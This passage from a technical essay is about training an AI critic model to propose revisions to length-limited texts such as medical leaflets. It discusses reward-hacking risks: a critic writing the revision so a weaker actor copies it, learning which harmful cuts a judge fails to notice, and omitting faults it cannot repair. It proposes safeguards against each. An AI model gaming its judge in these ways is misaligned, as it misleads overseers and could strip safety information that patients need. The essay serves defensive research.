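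That penalty would sometimes punish the critic for the actor's mistakes. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 19 models revise texts up to eight times while a program reported exactly what was still wrong. In the tasks that required an exact word count and certain phrases, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 99.6% of the time and Qwen3 8B only 9.6%. Staying under 300 words is much easier than hitting 300 exactly, but developers should still check that the actor can keep to the limit when given a trade known to be good, and add the penalty only if it can.

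### The training loop

Training should begin with supervised fine-tuning on the known trades from the planted items, so that the critic already names some cuts when reinforcement learning starts. Agarwal's team similarly fine-tuned a critic on correct instructions, which increased its rate of exact diagnoses on faulty images from 33.3% to 70.8%. The examples also included correct images, which the team repeated three times because they were scarce, and the share of correct images for which the critic suggested edits fell from 22.0% to 6.5%. Training for the critic described here should likewise include many drafts that need no change.

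The loop then has eight steps:

1. The actor revises a draft three times without a critique.
2. The critic lists the draft's faults. A judge scores this list, and the critic can't change it afterwards.
3. The system picks one listed fault at random, so that the critic can't steer it towards faults that are easy to repair.
4. The critic writes four separate answers for that fault. Each one names an addition and the exact cuts, or says "none found".
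5. The actor revises the draft three times under each proposed alternative. A program reports the word count, and the actor has a few chances to correct it.
6. Any revision still over the limit gets zero, as does "none found".
7. A judge who can't see the critiques compares the other revisions with the unassisted ones, in both orders, and scores the size of the difference.
8. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

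The four rewards in the table above have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 4.9. Dividing each reward by the standard deviation gives training weights of about −1.6, 0, +0.6 and +1.0. With a simple verdict of better or worse, the last two critiques would get the same weight.

If all four answers propose an alternative, the actor writes 15 revisions and the judge makes up to 24 comparisons for a single fault. This takes far more computation than asking for a helpfulness rating. Developers could save some of it by generating the unassisted revisions once and reusing them for every fault in the same draft.

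A judge from another developer should rescore a sample. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Claude Opus 4.8 rescored four critiques and their revisions for each of 200 prompts, and its top choice matched the training judge's on 89.5% of the prompts. High agreement would be reassuring, though two judges can miss the same problems.

When the requirements can't all be met, every revision violates at least one of them, so the reward for alternatives is always zero. The critic learns from these items only through the score for its list of faults, and that score should count the conflict between requirements as a fault.

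### Critics that write the revision themselves

A critic that is stronger than the actor can raise its reward by writing the whole leaflet and telling the actor to copy it. Gandhi's team observed this when Claude Opus 4.6 advised a weaker coding agent, Qwen3-32B. The agent solved 8.8% of its tasks alone, 26.8% with only high-level advice, and 40.6% when the critic could also suggest specific code. More than 30% of the lines in the agent's final code came straight from the critic in 23 of 50 sampled tasks with specific suggestions, compared with only one task with high-level advice.

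The copied code often worked, so copying is a problem only for some purposes. A publisher who only wants a good leaflet may be happy for the critic to write it. But the revision gain would then mostly measure how well the critic writes, and anyone given a complete new leaflet would have to work out what had changed and why.

One safeguard is to let the critic mark any passage for deletion but write no more than about 15 words of new text, so the actor would have to write most of the warning. The critique also has to pass its own check, as in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), which kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique was relevant and useful as guidance.

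This rule could make a strong critic much less useful. The drop from 40.6% to 26.8% is a rough indication, although Gandhi's team banned specific suggestions altogether, while this rule still allows exact cuts. The rule may not make a small critic any less useful. When the team trained an 8-billion-parameter critic on high-level advice, Qwen3-32B solved 13.8% of its tasks, compared with 12.6% when the training advice included specific code.

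### Cuts the judge does not notice

The reward depends on how accurately the judge measures what the leaflet lost. Suppose the critic proposes replacing the side effects section with the warning, a change that adds 8 points and loses 16. If the judge counts only 4 of the lost points, it will score the change at +4 instead of −8. That is more than the +3 for dropping the history section, so training would favour the harmful trade. Over many rounds, the critic could learn which kinds of loss the judge overlooks.

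Evidence from medical notes suggests that this is a serious risk. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write up doctors' consultations, reports how well AI judges could tell faulty notes from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when a note contained added or altered material, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a similar result, in which models reviewing answer keys caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. The explanation it reports is that a reviewer can question only what it can name, so to check for omissions it must first list everything that should be there.

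That suggests adding a safeguard before the judge sees the revision. A separate model lists the facts in the draft that patients need and checks whether each is still in the revision. On the medical notes, a method of this kind flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of those without one. It is therefore far from enough on its own, and it adds a model call for every fact on the list.

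The leaflet judge has an advantage over a judge of medical notes, because it sees both versions with the deletions marked and only has to decide how much each deletion matters. But the marking could make it too protective of the original text. Developers can test whether the judge misses harmful cuts or penalizes harmless ones by giving it revisions with each kind and checking its scores. If it still misses harmful cuts, the writer could argue for the deleted passages in a debate over the rival version, though this would take more computation and the writer might mislead the judge.

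### Real faults with no repair that fits

Rewarding only revision gain could teach the critic to leave out faults it can't repair, such as a dangerous dose that nobody can correct. A review system can drop faults even without this incentive. In SPECS, the stage that looked for problems of significance caught 53% of them, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

The main safeguards are scoring the list of faults separately and finalizing it before the critic proposes any alternatives. However, rewarding a critic for the faults it finds encourages long lists. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for covering the points in human critiques produced too many criticisms, and its results on other tests got worse. The researchers then used a score that also accounted for precision. Late in training, the model began repeating identical criticisms, so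 the researchers added a check for repetition to the instructions for the model that compared the critiques.

The score should therefore count each fault once and subtract points for each invented one. The draft may have faults that nobody planted, so a judge has to check any reported fault outside the planted list against the text before it is counted as invented. Experts should check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

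Subtracting points fairly for nitpicks as well would be harder. The two AI judges in Zhang and colleagues' study had an agreement score of 0.74 on whether a criticism was valid but only 0.52 on how much it mattered. It may be better to penalise only invented faults and limit nitpicks by capping the number of criticisms. Some nitpicks would still get through, and a cap that is too low could exclude a serious fault, so the critic should be able to exceed it for faults that make the work unsafe to publish.

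### Planted faults unlike natural ones

A critic that catches planted faults could still miss the ones writers make. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compared both kinds on the same hardware designs. Twelve models missed 28 of 504 bugs that language models had introduced while writing the designs, but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Planted bugs often changed a single visible symbol, while the natural ones were part of code that looked right throughout.

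Other evidence is more reassuring. The experts in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) could not reliably tell its planted bugs from natural ones. In *DataTrace* (2026), which tests how well models trace the causes of errors in data, planted and natural faults ranked three models in the same order. But that is only three models, and scores differed a lot between the two kinds of fault. The best model found the cause of 43% of the planted faults and 70% of the natural ones. Planted faults may therefore be adequate for comparing critics but give a poor estimate of how many real faults each would catch.

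Training on planted faults is riskier than testing with them. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to teach models to correct themselves by planting errors in their reasoning. The attempt failed, even though the planted errors included at least 95% of the calculation errors the models made in a multiplication task. With planted trades, a critic may also learn to recognise the style of the filler instead of judging what each passage is worth.

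The safeguard is a second test set of natural cases. Abstracts are a good source because journals limit their length and some authors post several versions online. Researchers could look for abstracts near the limit whose authors removed one thing to add another. The later version isn't always better, so experts would have to compare the two.

This takes a lot of expert time. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent about nine and a half minutes on each criticism. At that rate, having two experts judge each of 500 abstracts would take almost 160 hours, and comparing whole texts could well be slower. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on 100 planted errors, suggests weighting each type of error by how common it is in real papers. That would make planted tests more realistic, but nobody knows how common each type is.

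The planted items need checking too. In *RTLReviewBench*, most models at first seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one source. An audit traced all these misses to three faulty test items, and nine of the twelve models caught all the remaining bugs. A similar mistake in the leaflet test, such as a "good" trade that removes something patients need, would teach the critic to make bad cuts. Developers should have people check the known trades before training, keep the natural cases out of the training data, and stop training if scores keep rising on planted drafts but not on natural ones.
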